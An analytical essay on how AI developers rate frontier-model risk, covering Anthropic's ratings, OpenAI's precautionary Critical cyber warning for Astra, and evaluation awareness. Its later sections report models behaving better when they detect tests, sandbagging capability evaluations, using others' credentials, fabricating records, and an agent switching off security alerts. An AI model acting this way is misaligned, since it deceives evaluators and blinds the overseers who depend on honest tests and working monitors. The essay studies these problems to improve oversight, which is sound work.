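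Anthropic kept its risk rating for the automation of AI research at "low". ai.rud.is reports that the company was less confident in this rating than before because its best task-based tests had become too easy for its models. Greater uncertainty had raised the misalignment rating by one step but did not change this one. Anthropic may have had good reasons for the difference, since one step can cover a wide range, but the rating labels alone don't show them.

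The remaining measurements also conflicted. Anthropic uses an unreleased model, Model 2, internally. It scored 62.8% on a test of whether AI could stand in for the company's researchers, compared with 50.3% for Mythos 5. But it was only 1.5 points ahead on Anthropic's general capability index, a lead that thezvi equates with about a month of progress. He suspects that the index understates the capabilities of a model built for internal work.

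According to thezvi, METR's November figure of 1.9 for the acceleration at Anthropic was higher than the roughly 1.7 in the system card for one of the company's smaller Haiku models, partly because METR included internal models that the public data left out. Ajeya Cotra of METR thought Anthropic had already crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the safeguards the company requires as models become more capable.

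By August, Anthropic had reworded that threshold and the one for novel chemical and biological weapons. In the risk-management standards that Ziosi and colleagues survey, an organisation sets its criteria at the planning stage, before it analyses a risk. thezvi considered the new wording on research acceptable, though harder to follow, but thought the wording on weapons covered too few routes to harm. He accepts that a company must sometimes loosen a rule, but wants much stronger justification when a model is about to cross the threshold. Readers comparing ratings over time need to know whether the risk or the threshold changed.

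Faster progress also makes a rating go out of date sooner. The August rating covers only models that existed by 15 July, and Anthropic plans a new report every three to six months. If each report comes out a month after its cutoff date, that date could be seven months past when the next report appears. At 1.9 times the old speed, seven months brings as much progress as about 13 months did before.

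When METR's findings came out, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish promised a report within weeks on where the company stood against its policy (ETV Bharat, *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026). On 30 November the company paused the general release of new advanced models. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that safety and security measures had to keep up with development (Eadicicco, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, 2026). The pause need not contradict August's "low" rating, because a rating of present models doesn't show whether safeguards are keeping pace with development.

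### What "cannot rule out" means

OpenAI's statement of 7 August concerned the Critical level for cybersecurity in its Preparedness Framework. A model reaches that level if it can, with little or no human help, find unknown flaws in well-secured systems or plan and carry out sophisticated attacks on well-protected targets. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Flags Possibly 'Critical' Cybersecurity Capabilities Of Its Upcoming AI Model Astra* (2026) quotes the company as saying preliminary evaluations were strong enough that "we cannot rule out Critical capability level at this time".

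OpenAI stressed that it had not classified Astra as Critical, but it took precautions before it knew whether that rating applied. It isolated test environments more strictly, restricted the model's access to networks and tools, and paused work on Astra that did not meet the new requirements, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026). It had taken the same approach in 2025, when its models began to show advanced abilities in biology.

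The rule behind this compares the threshold with the upper end of an uncertain estimate instead of its middle. The table uses an invented scale on which Critical begins at 100.

| Evidence | Best estimate | 90% interval | Safeguards if the best estimate decides | Safeguards if the upper end decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A few early tests | 70 | 30 to 110 | No | Yes |
| Many tests, same estimate | 70 | 50 to 90 | No | No |
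| Many tests, higher estimate | 110 | 90 to 130 | Yes | Yes |

In the first row, safeguards are required because evidence is lacking, and in the second, they are lifted because the evidence has improved. A developer who wants to avoid safeguards therefore has a reason to test more. If safeguards depended only on the best estimate of risk, the same developer could benefit from not investigating possible risks.

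The case for the rule rests on unequal costs. Suppose that restricting a harmless model would cost $50 million, and failing to restrict a Critical one would cause $2 billion of damage. With p as the chance that the model is Critical, restrictions pay for themselves when

p × $2 billion > $50 million

which means whenever p is above 2.5%. Waiting until the level is more likely than not would be far too late.

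Readers can't tell from the phrase what p is, or how large it must be before OpenAI acts. The phrase would fit a 3% chance or a 60% chance, although outsiders might prepare very differently for the two. Taken literally, it would fit almost any capable model, because tests can never bring the chance to zero. OpenAI must therefore allow some tolerance for error, and readers can't check whether it applies the same tolerance each time.

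The phrase also does not specify what evidence would reverse the decision. OpenAI could name a result in advance, such as 300 independent attempts on well-protected test systems without a success. That would make it harder to lift the safeguards for commercial reasons, or to keep them once they were no longer needed. A record of how often models that OpenAI could not clear later proved to be Critical would also help, because it would gradually show how likely that outcome is when OpenAI uses the phrase.

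### From a warning to a designation

OpenAI designated Astra as Critical on 1 September, 25 days after the warning. Fried (2026) reports in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber capabilities* that OpenAI planned a broad release soon, but that only a small group of testers would get the full hacking capabilities.

In August OpenAI had said that it was still testing Astra and would ask government agencies and independent safety organisations to examine the model before deployment. Either OpenAI's tests or the outside examinations could have decided the designation. To judge the change, an outsider would need the deciding results, because two different findings could lead to the same designation. New tests may have shown that Astra was more capable than OpenAI had thought, or they may have confirmed an estimate that was already above the threshold and narrowed the range around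 it. Only the first finding would be a reason to expect greater capability from similar models.

Either way, the early warning was useful because OpenAI had stricter controls in place for 25 days when it would otherwise have treated a Critical model as if it were not Critical. One confirmed warning is weak evidence of how often the rule raises false alarms, but even frequent false alarms could be worth accepting when a missed warning would do much more harm than a false one, as in the example.

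### When models recognise the test

A developer can rule out a level only if it trusts a model's poor test result. That is harder when models can tell that they are being tested. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* notes that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all tie safeguard and deployment decisions to thresholds informed by such evaluations.

Anthropic considers two ways a model could distort test results, according to Kumari's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*. The model may behave better when it recognises a test, which makes its propensity for harm look too low. It may also sandbag, or deliberately underperform, on a test of dangerous abilities, which makes it look less capable than it is. Propensity and capability both go into the same rating, so their errors would add up.

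Suppose that a model misbehaves in 1% of ordinary tasks but in only 0.1% of those it recognises as tests, and that it recognises 80% of tests. The measured rate is then

0.8 × 0.1% + 0.2 × 1% = 0.28%

which is less than a third of the true one. A larger test would give 0.28% more precisely, but would bring it no closer to 1%.

A forecaster can't compensate by multiplying every result by three or four, because tests can also make models look worse than they are in real use. In a study published on 3 November, Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen of OpenAI compared how six models responded to warnings in a safety test and in similar real programming work. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) reports that all six did worse in the test, by 10 to 37 percentage points. The models' written reasoning mentioned being in a test in 57% to 84% of test runs, depending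 on the model, and in 5% to 24% of real ones.

The models' success rate depended on what they took the test to be about. They succeeded 61% of the time when they correctly identified it as a test of respecting warnings, but only 23% of the time when they mistook it for a test of resisting malicious instructions hidden in the text. The overall rate was 46%, so clearer wording might raise the score by up to 15 points without making the model any safer. The real tasks matched the tests only approximately and the study covered only six models, but its results are good reason to doubt any fixed correction.

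OpenAI had already found that models' awareness of being evaluated influenced the results of alignment tests. On 3 December it added that each generation of models gets better at spotting artificial data and inconsistent responses from tools. A test that seemed realistic to one generation may therefore seem artificial to the next. If scores change between two models, developers could mistake better recognition of the test for a change in behaviour. OpenAI warned that it could overestimate or underestimate how often models will misbehave in real use.

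RBC-Ukraine's *OpenAI обнаружила слепую зону безопасности ИИ* reports that OpenAI wants to combine three kinds of evidence, including results from fixed tests and from AI agents that search for failures. Fixed tests let the company compare models, but models may recognise the tests. The agents can find behaviour nobody had thought to test, and have already caught models using other people's credentials and fabricating records. But what they find depends on their access and resources, so their results can't provide the rate of misbehaviour that a risk model needs.

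Monitoring of real work can supply a rate only if it keeps running. In one case inside OpenAI, a user told an agent not to send messages on Slack. The agent took this to include notifications from the monitoring system and turned off the security alerts. The behaviour that the alerts were meant to reveal would therefore have lowered any later count of them.
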